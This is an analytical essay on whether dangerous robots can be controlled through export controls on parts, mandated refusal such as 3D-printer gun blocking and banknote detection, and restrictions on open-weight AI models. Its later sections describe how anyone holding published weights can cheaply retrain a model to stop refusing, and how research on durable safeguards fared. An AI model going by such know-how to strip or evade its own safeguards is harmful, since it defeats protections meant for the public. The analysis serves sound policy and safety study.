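In April 2025 China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, and of certain magnets. In October it announced controls on five more elements, on processing technology, and on some foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. It suspended the October measures in November, after a summit with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

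The April licences are still in force, as the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. China has also suspended, until 27 January, its ban on selling germanium, which is needed for thermal-camera lenses, to the United States. Its ban on exporting dual-use goods to American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

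The April controls had quick effects. By mid-2025 some defence contractors had been offered samarium, another of the seven elements, at 60 times its normal price, and carmakers had slowed production. There is less evidence that the controls affected robot production. Elon Musk has said that magnet supply affected production of Optimus, but Tesla built so few robots in 2025 that its other problems may have mattered as much. Chinese robot makers can buy magnets in China without an export licence, and worldwide humanoid shipments, nearly all from China, grew rapidly while the controls were in force.

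Robots are also a tiny part of the magnet market. Suppose, for illustration, that each humanoid needs four kilograms of magnets. The 750,000 humanoids that IDC expects companies to ship in 2030 would then need 3,000 tonnes, or 1 per cent of the roughly 300,000 tonnes that China produced in 2024. Officials could approve carmakers' orders and refuse those of robot makers, but diverting 1 per cent of that output from other industries would supply every robot.

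### Scarce, hard to replace and seldom needed elsewhere

A part is a usable chokepoint for keeping dangerous robots out of the wrong hands only if few firms can make it, robot makers can't design around it, and other industries seldom need it. When other industries seldom need the part, controls do less harm to honest buyers, and a dishonest buyer has fewer legitimate orders to hide among.

Magnets meet the first two conditions and clearly fail the third. Batteries meet the conditions less well, because several countries make them and almost every industry uses them. Cutting off the supply of batteries can still disrupt a manufacturer for a while. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had spent years building a supply chain outside China but still bought its batteries there. Skydio had to ration batteries to its customers, including the US military,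 while it looked for new suppliers.

Strain-wave gears come from few firms and have a fairly small market, but Unitree has shown that a humanoid can work with simpler gears. Force sensors are a similarly weak chokepoint, since a robot can do many jobs without a precise sense of touch. Planetary roller screws come closest to meeting all three conditions. They matter most in robots that carry heavy loads, so checks on the few firms that sell them might slow the spread of unusually strong humanoids without affecting many other products, though weaker robots would still be easy to build.

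This test suits a safety regulator but not a government in a trade dispute. China's magnet controls gave it power over other countries because carmakers and arms manufacturers needed the magnets too. The controls' success as a bargaining tool is therefore poor evidence that similar controls would make robots safer.

### A million machines or one

Export controls on drone motors would hinder an army more than a person who wants a single drone. Ukraine's target of 400,000 FPV drones a month requires 1.6 million motors, at four motors each. If a control stopped 99 per cent of them, the remaining 16,000 would be enough for only 4,000 drones. That would be disastrous for the army, but 4,000 people could still build one drone each.

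Higher prices have the same uneven effect. In 2025, a flight controller and motor controller that met American military rules against Chinese electronics cost about $180 together, compared with about $70 for a Chinese set. The extra $110 per drone would add $44 million a month for a buyer of 400,000 drones a month, but only $110 in total for someone planning a single attack with one drone.

Skill is also less of an obstacle for an individual. Tollast notes that a dedicated hobbyist can assemble a drone motor by hand. Allan Evans, head of the American drone company Unusual Machines, told him that the hard part is making 10,000 identical motors at an acceptable cost. An individual doesn't need that consistency, and doesn't need to make anything if a shop sells the finished machine.

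Export controls on parts would not stop someone who needs only one humanoid unless they made humanoids scarce for everyone, including the households and small firms that want them for ordinary work.

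## 3D printers that must refuse to print guns

If a government can't keep parts away from a determined person, it might require the machine itself to refuse harmful jobs. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could require this of 3D printers, which build objects from a digital design, usually in thin layers of melted plastic. Printers resemble commodity robots in that they are cheap, they can do many different jobs, many companies sell them, and owners often replace their software. Supporters of such rules can point to colour copiers, which have refused to copy banknotes for more than twenty years.

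### How many guns people print

A trade association estimates that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million now, according to *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The cheapest cost a few hundred dollars. American police reported to federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. These guns have no serial numbers, and their makers avoid a licensed dealer's background check.

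Nobody knows how many of the 27,500 came from a printer, because the federal count also includes guns that people assembled from kits. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* reports that New York police seized about 100 printed firearms in 2019 and more than 600 in 2022, and that printed firearms made up roughly a tenth of all weapons seized in 2024. The Harris County District Attorney's Office's *Harris County District Attorney Sean Teare Calls on Manufacturers of 3D Printers* cites a rise of nearly 1,000 per cent across 20 large cities, though the starting number may have been very small.

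The printed share has probably grown since 2023, partly because of earlier regulation of gun kits. Everytown Research, part of the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety, finds that this regulation greatly reduced the supply of kits and that people who wanted to make their own guns increasingly printed frames instead. The frame holds the firing mechanism, and American law generally treats it as the gun.

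### What New York and California require

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). It forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless the printer has "blocking technology" (New York State Senate, *Three-dimensional printers*, 2026). This technology must check every file before printing and refuse any that would produce a firearm or an illegal part. The law's definitions also cover computer-controlled milling machines, which cut shapes out of solid material (New York State Senate, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers*, 2026).

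The ban will not start for some time:

1. State agencies convene a group of experts within 90 days of the law taking effect.
2. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards.
3. The state then has nine months to issue rules.
4. The ban begins one year after the rules.

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the ban would begin three years after the law takes effect. According to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, the law was expected to take effect in summer 2026, so the ban could begin around summer 2029. If the group decides that blocking isn't technologically feasible, there will be no rules and no ban until it changes its mind.

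California's law depends on ASTM International, a private standards organisation. In June the bill still included a state list of approved printers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Later amendments removed the fixed deadlines and made everything wait for ASTM, as Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* explains. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) has the final text, which became law on 26 September.

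| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who sells or delivers a printer in the state | Manufacturers and anyone else who sells a printer in the state |
| What the printer must refuse | Firearms, their major components, unfinished frames and parts that turn a gun into a machine gun | Firearms and machine-gun conversion devices |
| What must happen first | Experts recommend standards and the state issues rules | ASTM publishes a standard that shows blocking is feasible, and the state issues guidance or rules |
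| Start, if officials use all the time allowed | About summer 2029 | Mid-2030 if the standard is ready by July 2027, or mid-2032 if it arrives just before July 2029 |
| Exceptions | Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences, after the attorney general approves the purchase | Printers used only for making film and television props; the state may add others |
| How the plan could fail | The experts find blocking infeasible | ASTM publishes nothing by 1 July 2029, and the state may stop checking |

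Neither law requires owners to alter or give up printers they already have, and Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, describes existing machines as exempt. It is less clear whether owners may resell them, because neither law has a general exception for second-hand sales. California also dropped a proposal to make it a crime to disable the blocker in order to make guns. The two laws therefore apply mainly to shops and manufacturers, and the number of printers in use without blockers will keep growing until at least 2029.

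### Checking a file before it prints

Someone designs or downloads a 3D model, and a program called a slicer divides it into layers and converts them into a long list of movements. The printer normally receives this list rather than the model itself, and carries out the movements one by one.

The slicer is the easiest place to check for a gun part, because it has the whole model and usually runs on an ordinary computer. Checking inside the printer is harder. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, shows that the instructions for one simple rectangular part took up 173,490 lines, and argues that many printers' small processors could not rebuild the shape from such a list. A manufacturer could send each job to a server for checking, or make the printer accept only instructions that an approved slicer has digitally signed.

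Software can then compare the file with known gun designs. The simplest method calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and looks for an exact match, so any edit to the file defeats it. Other programs measure the shape itself, or use AI to judge images of the object from several angles. *C3PO*, a 2018 proposal for a recognition module inside the printer, also considered using a camera to monitor the object as it printed. It called robust recognition an "arduous journey", and much of the difficulty remains.

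Many gun parts look like harmless mechanical parts. Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, points out that a gun's safety switch closely resembles a switch for a door. Even expensive engineering software can't determine what a spring is for. Designers can also change a part's shape without changing what it does, so a list of known designs goes out of date.

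Open-source software is a bigger problem. Most printers run on code that anyone can read and change, so someone could publish a version without the check. Weinberg thinks popular packages might leave it out by default. Many owners would then remove the check without meaning to, because they wanted a new feature or a faster print.

### How accurate are the detectors?

In an early study, *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on a set of 61,340 small images, and it classified guns with 98.16 per cent accuracy. But most files people print have nothing to do with guns. If one file in 10,000 were a gun part, and the network were wrong equally often about guns and harmless objects, it would block about 187 harmless files for each gun part it caught.

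The Columbia benchmark reports much lower error rates. Its researchers took 28 known designs for a device that makes a semi-automatic Glock pistol fire automatically, and created thousands of disguised versions. They tested four detectors on about 4,000 of these and 1,000 harmless models. The best detector, which recognises a shape by how its surface would vibrate, missed two of the devices and raised no false alarms. It took about a tenth of a second per file on a laptop. Exact file matching did no better than chance.

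This is good evidence that screening in the slicer can be fast, which weakens Weinberg's objection about the computing required. It is much weaker evidence about guns in general, because the detectors looked for only one kind of part and the researchers acknowledge that a truly new design would get through. A thousand harmless files are also too few to establish a very low error rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in a thousand. If 3 million printers each received one new design a week, up to 9,000 designs would be wrongly blocked weekly. The researchers want a rate below one in 10,000, which would reduce the number to fewer than 300.

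Harmless look-alikes are a harder test. In *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to stop AI services that turn photographs into printable models from producing weapons, restricted keys and similar objects. Their best AI shape filter correctly cleared only 67.3 per cent of harmless look-alikes such as toy guns, while a simple statistical measure of shape cleared 87.6 per cent. Several safeguards combined let through less than 1 per cent of the harmful shapes, but also blocked 11 per cent of harmless requests. A printer with that error rate would refuse about one in nine of a hobbyist's harmless prints.

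These results come from AI generators, so they don't show what a printer's error rate would be. But they suggest that the Columbia figures would get worse once a detector had to cover many kinds of gun parts and tell them apart from toys, film props and plumbing.

### Privacy, locked printers and the teenager with a download

EFF opposes the laws partly because they could harm people who will never print a gun. If printers send files to a server, the manufacturer can see a company's unreleased product or an artist's unfinished work. If printers accept instructions from only one slicer, owners depend on that manufacturer's software and may be unable to use their printers when support ends. The same scanning system could later search for copyright violations. In an Associated Press story carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, EFF's Rory Mir said the software might mistake harmless pipes or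 an S-shaped wall hanger for gun parts.

New York's legislators addressed some of these complaints before the final vote. They dropped a requirement to sell every machine in person and reduced the charge for sharing gun files from a felony to a misdemeanour, according to *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026). They also added the exception for gunsmiths. But aerospace firms and medical device makers still have no exception, although EFF had warned that they use expensive milling machines every day.

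Prosecutors stress that printing has made it easy to get a gun without a background check. In June 2026 twenty of them asked Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge in a letter to put gun-printing blockers in every printer they sell in the United States. Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026) argues that one state's rules are not enough because gun traffickers cross state borders. Everytown cites the case of an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns.

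EFF and the prosecutors are partly talking about different people. A skilled designer would get past a blocker, as EFF maintains, but a teenager who downloads a well-known file and presses "print" might not, especially on a new printer with its standard software. The prosecutors' choice of three companies also shows that the market is more concentrated than Weinberg's description suggests, so a blocker installed by default could reach many ordinary owners. How long it would stop them from printing guns depends on how quickly skilled users shared a way around it.

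The industry is divided. The head of the Association of 3D Printing told the Associated Press that the group supports both states' legislation, but added, "it's not going to work". Physna, which develops shape-recognition software and would profit from a law requiring manufacturers to buy such software, says the technology is ready.

### Laws against the act, the file or the part

About a third of American states already ban or regulate homemade guns without serial numbers. These laws apply to the person who makes the gun rather than to the printer, which is the approach Weinberg prefers, according to 3D Printing Industry. They place no burden on other printer owners and don't depend on recognising a gun's shape. Their weakness is that police usually learn about a printed gun only after someone has made it, and often after someone has used it.

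Laws can also cover people who help others make guns. A 2025 California law makes it illegal to knowingly aid the unlawful manufacture of a gun, including on a printer, according to the California Attorney General's *Regulations*. The law also puts duties on businesses that sell gun-making machines, accessories or separate barrels. Design-sharing sites can also restrict files. ABC News (2025) reports that one such site, Thingiverse, agreed in 2025 to improve its screening, and that a later test found many weapon files were gone. Thingiverse cannot remove copies on other sites.

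Barrels are a better chokepoint than printers in one respect. A plastic frame generally needs a metal barrel to make a durable gun, and people rarely buy gun barrels for anything else, so a check on barrel sales puts almost no burden on someone who prints toys. Some people would still get around the check, because skilled people can make barrels and many firms sell them. The federal restrictions on gun kits, which the Supreme Court upheld in March 2025, also control parts. They made kits harder to buy, but some kit customers bought printers.

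### Why copiers refuse banknotes

Banknote blocking uses at least two systems. The better known is a pattern of five small rings that many central banks print repeatedly on their notes, often disguised as part of the artwork. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified it in 2002 after a colour copier refused to copy banknotes. He named it the EURion constellation because the rings on euro notes reminded him of the constellation Orion. A copier that detects rings of the right size and spacing stops or spoils the copy, without having to recognize the rest of the note.

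Image software uses a different detector. A group of central banks developed the Counterfeit Deterrence System and supplies it to companies as a finished module, without telling them exactly how it works. Adobe built it into Photoshop in 2003, and users discovered it when Photoshop refused to open pictures of banknotes. Companies adopted the system voluntarily, and the central banks needed to persuade only the few firms that made most colour copiers, printers and professional image software. Weinberg notes that those firms already discouraged customers from modifying their products.

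Judging by counterfeiting figures, the blocks seem less effective than they are reputed to be. According to the US Secret Service, inkjet and laser printers produced less than 1 per cent of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in 1995 and nearly 60 per cent in the 2013 financial year. Digital printing had become cheap, and many counterfeiters had found equipment or software that let them print banknotes. There might have been much more counterfeiting without the blocks, but nobody tested this.

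The number of counterfeit notes is still small. The European Central Bank counted 554,000 counterfeit euro notes withdrawn from circulation in 2024, down from 899,000 in 2015. The 2024 figure was about 18 for every million genuine notes. New security features probably explain some of the fall. They also help to explain why printers that fail to block counterfeiting do so little damage. A home-printed note has to get past a shopkeeper or a machine that checks for holograms and special ink, but a printed gun can be fired without passing any such check.

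### Why gun files are harder to block

The central banks had a great advantage because they design the banknotes. They can put a mark on each note that machines can easily find, and a counterfeiter who leaves it out makes a worse forgery. Gun designers have no reason to mark their files, and a gun part can change shape and still work.

The banks also supply one detector to everyone. New York's law allows the state to build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with manufacturers. That would help, but each company would still have to build or buy a detector and update it as new designs appeared. The library would also need good security, because if it leaked, the people the law is meant to stop could get the files.

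Hardly anyone has an honest reason to copy a banknote at full size, so there is little demand for copiers that don't block it. Owners of 3D printers change their software all the time for reasons unrelated to guns, and a blocker that spoils one legitimate print in nine would give them another reason to do so. When thousands of honest people want to remove a limit, someone will make a tool that removes it easily, and a hostile owner can use that tool too.

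The last difference is how much leakage society can tolerate. Suppose people make 100,000 attempts a year to copy a $50 note and 100 attempts a year to kill someone with a machine, and a block stops 95 per cent of both. US agencies value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so $10 million is a cautious figure for the harm of each killing.

| | Copied banknotes | Killings |
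|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100,000 | 100 |
| Attempts that succeed at 5% leakage | 5,000 | 5 |
| Harm per success | $50 | $10 million |
| Total harm a year | $250,000 | $50 million |

Killings with 3D-printed guns are a thousand times rarer than counterfeit banknotes but do 200 times as much harm. To reduce that harm to the level caused by counterfeit banknotes, the block on printing guns could let through only one attempt in 4,000.

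Even this comparison overstates how well the block would work, because people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. One success may be all a killer needs, whereas it gains a forger $50. In practice the attempts are not independent, since a method that works once will usually work for everyone who copies it.

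A 95 per cent block is still useful, because it cuts deaths in the example from 100 to five. But a government would need some other way to prevent the remaining five.

### Must a robot refuse to attack a person?

A rule that robots must refuse to attack people is mostly similar to a rule that printers must refuse to print guns. A single success can be enough to cause grave harm. An attack also has no fixed pattern that a detector could look for. Pushing someone may be an assault or may save them from a car, and a care robot holding a patient's wrist makes much the same movement as one restraining a victim. A robot may also be unable to tell that a parcel it is carrying is dangerous. DJI's no-fly zones were an easier problem because airports have fixed locations.

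The rule does resemble banknote blocking in one way, because very few owners want a robot that attacks people. But they may still want to remove the software that enforces the rule. Researchers need direct control of the joints, and carers or sports coaches would lose patience with a robot that kept mistaking ordinary contact for violence. Unlocking the robot to fix these problems may also remove its refusal to attack people. If the refusal is part of an open-weight model, people can also train it away.

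A narrower rule, such as requiring robots to slow down and limit their force whenever a person is within reach, would be closer to the banknote pattern. The robot would only have to detect a person and measure distance, speed and force, which engineers can test in a laboratory, and would not have to judge anyone's intentions. Such a limit would prevent many accidents. It could also stop a hijacker who can give the robot ordinary commands but can't change its control software. The limit would have to be built into the robot's body to stop a hostile owner, for example by using motors too weak to cause serious injury.

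## Open-weight models: software that cannot be recalled

If a robot's refusal to harm people is built into its AI model, how long that refusal lasts depends on who holds the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can change it overnight, since customers only send requests and get answers back. If the company publishes the weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training, anyone can copy the file and run it without the company. Several good robot models are open-weight in this sense, as are many of China's strongest general-purpose models.

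### What a developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use the model, so it won't notice someone planning an attack. It also can't turn a user away or close an account. It can't recall the model, because deleting the original leaves every copy in place, and it can't enforce an update, because each user decides whether to install a safer version.

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, faced this problem in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai delayed the public release for about two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and at first offered the most sensitive functions only to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed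 or used the model once the weights were public (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Its checks on users could protect those functions only while the weights stayed private.

Published models are also hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Officials who want to remove foreign technology can find a radio on a phone mast more easily than a renamed model inside a product.

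This loss of control benefits honest users, who can keep their data on their own machines and whose access nobody can cut off. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, it used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 because guardrails kept the leading American models from helping.

### Can safeguards survive publication?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train them to stop refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. Some models refuse little even without this retraining. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous hacking and biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

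Researchers have tried to make safeguards last longer. One early method simulated tampering during training so that the model learned to resist it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that modest changes to the attack could defeat such defences, which had looked strong in their designers' own tests.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents about biological threats. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after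 training, and filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

Filters also miss some documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues tried to confine what a model learned about a chosen subject to one set of weights during training, then deleted those weights. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the test subject, an attacker needed seven times as many training steps to restore the knowledge as they did after a standard unlearning method.

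These results are encouraging for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most users never need it. They are much less encouraging for robots, because the skills a household robot could use to hurt someone, such as gripping, lifting, pushing and walking up to a person, are also the ones it needs to do its job. Filtering them out of the training data would leave the robot useless.

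### How far behind the open models are

If the best models stayed closed and open ones were years behind, none of this would matter much for a while. The current gap is a matter of months. Between January and May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute had put it at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

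Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests probably understate the lag.

A test more relevant to robots uses questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which require some understanding of how objects fit together. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind. By comparison, New York's printer law may take three years to come into force.

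### How a robot model works

A vision-language-action model is a chatbot's close relative that produces movements instead of sentences. Perlo and colleagues describe the idea as treating control as the prediction of the next token. OpenVLA, which Kim, Pertsch and colleagues released in 2024, shows how that works:

1. A camera takes a picture, and two image-recognition networks turn it into numbers that a language model can process.
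2. The language model reads those numbers together with an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate".
3. It predicts seven tokens. Three stand for a change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Each token picks one of 256 possible values.
4. Software converts the tokens into a small movement, and the robot takes another picture.

On a good desktop graphics card, the cycle repeats about six times a second. Many newer models add a separate component that plans a short run of smooth movements at once, so the arm doesn't pause between steps.

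Open models were competitive in this field early on. In tests on 29 tasks, OpenVLA succeeded more often than RT-2-X, a closed Google model with almost eight times as many parameters, by 16.5 percentage points. These are five of the models that anyone could download by early 2026:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Licence | Hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 7 billion | MIT for the code, Meta's Llama 2 terms for the weights | Graphics card with about 16 GB of memory |
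| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | June 2025 | 450 million | Apache 2.0 | Ordinary laptop or small graphics card |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | September 2025 | About 3 billion | Apache 2.0 | Graphics card with more than 8 GB |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | December 2025 | 3 billion | Nvidia's own | Desktop graphics card or Jetson Thor |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | February 2026 | 4.7 billion | Apache 2.0 | Desktop graphics card |

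Developers replace such models every few months, so the table shows typical sizes rather than ranking the models. All five fit on consumer gaming hardware. None can make a humanoid competent in an unfamiliar building, and most need extra training on the owner's robot before they work well.

### Far below the legal thresholds

If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the European Union presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The operations used to train a robot model come mainly from training the underlying language model and from the robot training that follows.

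OpenVLA's robot training ran on 64 Nvidia A100 chips for 14 days, or about 21,500 chip-hours. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, and 40 per cent of that is a reasonable guess at what training achieves:

21,500 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 10²² operations

Training compute for the language model is usually estimated at six operations per parameter for each token of training text. OpenVLA builds on the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Xiaomi's model builds on a smaller version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, but Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. The figure for Xiaomi's robot training is assumed to be ten times OpenVLA's.

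| Operations | OpenVLA (2024) | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 8.4 × 10²² | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Added training on images and text | Small | About 5 × 10²² |
| Robot training | 10²² | 10²³ (assumed) |
| Total | About 9 × 10²² | About 10²⁴ |
| Share of the EU threshold | About a hundredth | About a tenth |
| Share of California's threshold | About a thousandth | About a hundredth |

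The sums leave out the image-recognition networks inside OpenVLA, which Google and Meta had already trained. Including them would raise OpenVLA's total somewhat but not tenfold.

The 2026 model is smaller than the 2024 one but took about ten times as much computing. If the computing used for robot models kept growing tenfold every 20 months, a model would cross the European threshold in late 2027. That would run against the trend in AI chips, where falling costs bring more and more capability under a fixed limit. But the growth comes almost entirely from the language model, so any new duties would fall mainly on a language-model developer such as Alibaba. The robot developer's own share of the computing stays small. At $2 an hour for each A100, OpenVLA's robot training would have cost $43,000, and its 64 chips provide about 3 per cent of the computing power at which the new American rule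 on rented chips applies.

A lower threshold wouldn't help much. If regulators set it at 10²² operations to catch robot training, it would also catch many ordinary language models, and it wouldn't affect weights people have already downloaded. Perlo and colleagues note that a shortage of data from the physical world has traditionally been the bottleneck in this field, and that open datasets are partly removing it. OpenVLA was trained on about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations, all from public collections.

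### Keeping the best planner on a server

Defenders of control could fairly reply that being able to pick up a cup doesn't make a robot much of a threat, and that the hard part is planning a long errand in a strange building. Such planning may need a much larger model, which companies can keep on their servers. Google took roughly this route in September 2025, when it offered its planning model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 over the internet and gave the model that moves the robot only to selected partners.

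A hosted planner restores all four powers, and a government can use them too. The Brennan Center reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend every foreign national's access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, apparently because of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Such an order could not have stopped people from using a model whose weights were already public. But the order was very blunt, because it applied to foreign customers regardless of what they used the models for.

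It is often technically feasible to run a robot's planner remotely. The robot has to control its balance on board, but it can wait a second or two for a decision about which room to search next. However, connections fail in basements, on farms and after disasters, and hospitals may not want video of patients leaving the building. Companies that sell to those customers will want a planner that works offline, and one that is good enough for a nurse or a farmer is probably also good enough for a hostile owner.

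The provider would also have trouble recognising a harmful errand, since "take this parcel to the third floor" is an ordinary request, though its logs would help detectives afterwards. Running fifty robots at once would require fifty streams of requests, which a provider might notice, so hosted planning looks more useful against large attacks than against a single robot.

Open-weight models limit how long this approach can work. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If the same lag held for robot planning, an ability available only on company servers in January 2027 would run on a home computer by January 2028. It might take longer, because Epoch measured general performance, not performance on robot errands. A hostile owner willing to steer the robot manually wouldn't need a planning model.

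### American proposals to restrict Chinese models

Some American officials want to restrict Chinese open models in particular, because many of the strongest are Chinese. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the administration considered three measures in 2025: putting several Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist; issuing a security warning; and making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

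The arrival of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, but after an outcry in Silicon Valley the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. An expert explained in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the federal scheme for working with developers before they release a model doesn't restrict the use of Chinese models.

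What has happened since is fairly modest:

- **September.** A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
- **October.** The Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies (Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)).
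- **November.** Officials discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

The Reuters report overstates things slightly when it adds that officials have stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, given the DeepSeek order and Zhipu's existing place on the Entity List. Zhipu's case also suggests that a listing does little to limit the spread of open-weight models, because the company has kept publishing models and Americans have kept downloading them.

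A disclosure rule would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, but not to a private robot owner. Even if everyone obeyed a ban on Chinese models, that owner could still use American open models from Meta, Nvidia or Reflection AI. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that the United States lacks an open model that can compete on price and performance, but a hostile owner may need only an adequate one.

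### Limit the spread, or prepare for it?

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who develops and obtains AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They urged governments to also work on reducing the harm from AI that spreads despite these controls.

Policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of AI capability that a government might try to control. The frontier is whatever the best model can do at the time. Reaching it stays expensive, so a government can watch the few companies that do. A fixed capability is one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. It may be very expensive to achieve the first time, yet run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Most worries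 about misuse concern fixed capabilities, so a government trying to contain one for good would have to watch more people every year and would still catch fewer of them.

Nuclear weapons differ from open-weight models because they need enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* observes that this physical bottleneck made non-proliferation at least partly enforceable. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually inspectors would have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

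Toner still thinks governments should act. Dangerous abilities appear in closed models before they reach open ones, and she calls this interval an adaptation buffer. Society then knows what is coming and can secure power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. She supports short delays to open releases, which would lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts, which would let it start earlier. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and she doesn't apply the argument to the risk of AI systems taking control.

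Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan took a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence. Governments already seem to be moving towards this position, at least on hacking. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that they can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people.

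The best answer from defenders of control is that Toner's buffer exists only because some companies withhold their models. They can add that wrongly withholding weights is easier to correct than wrongly publishing them, because a company can publish later but cannot recall what it has published. Months are also too short for much adaptation. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Around the same time, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

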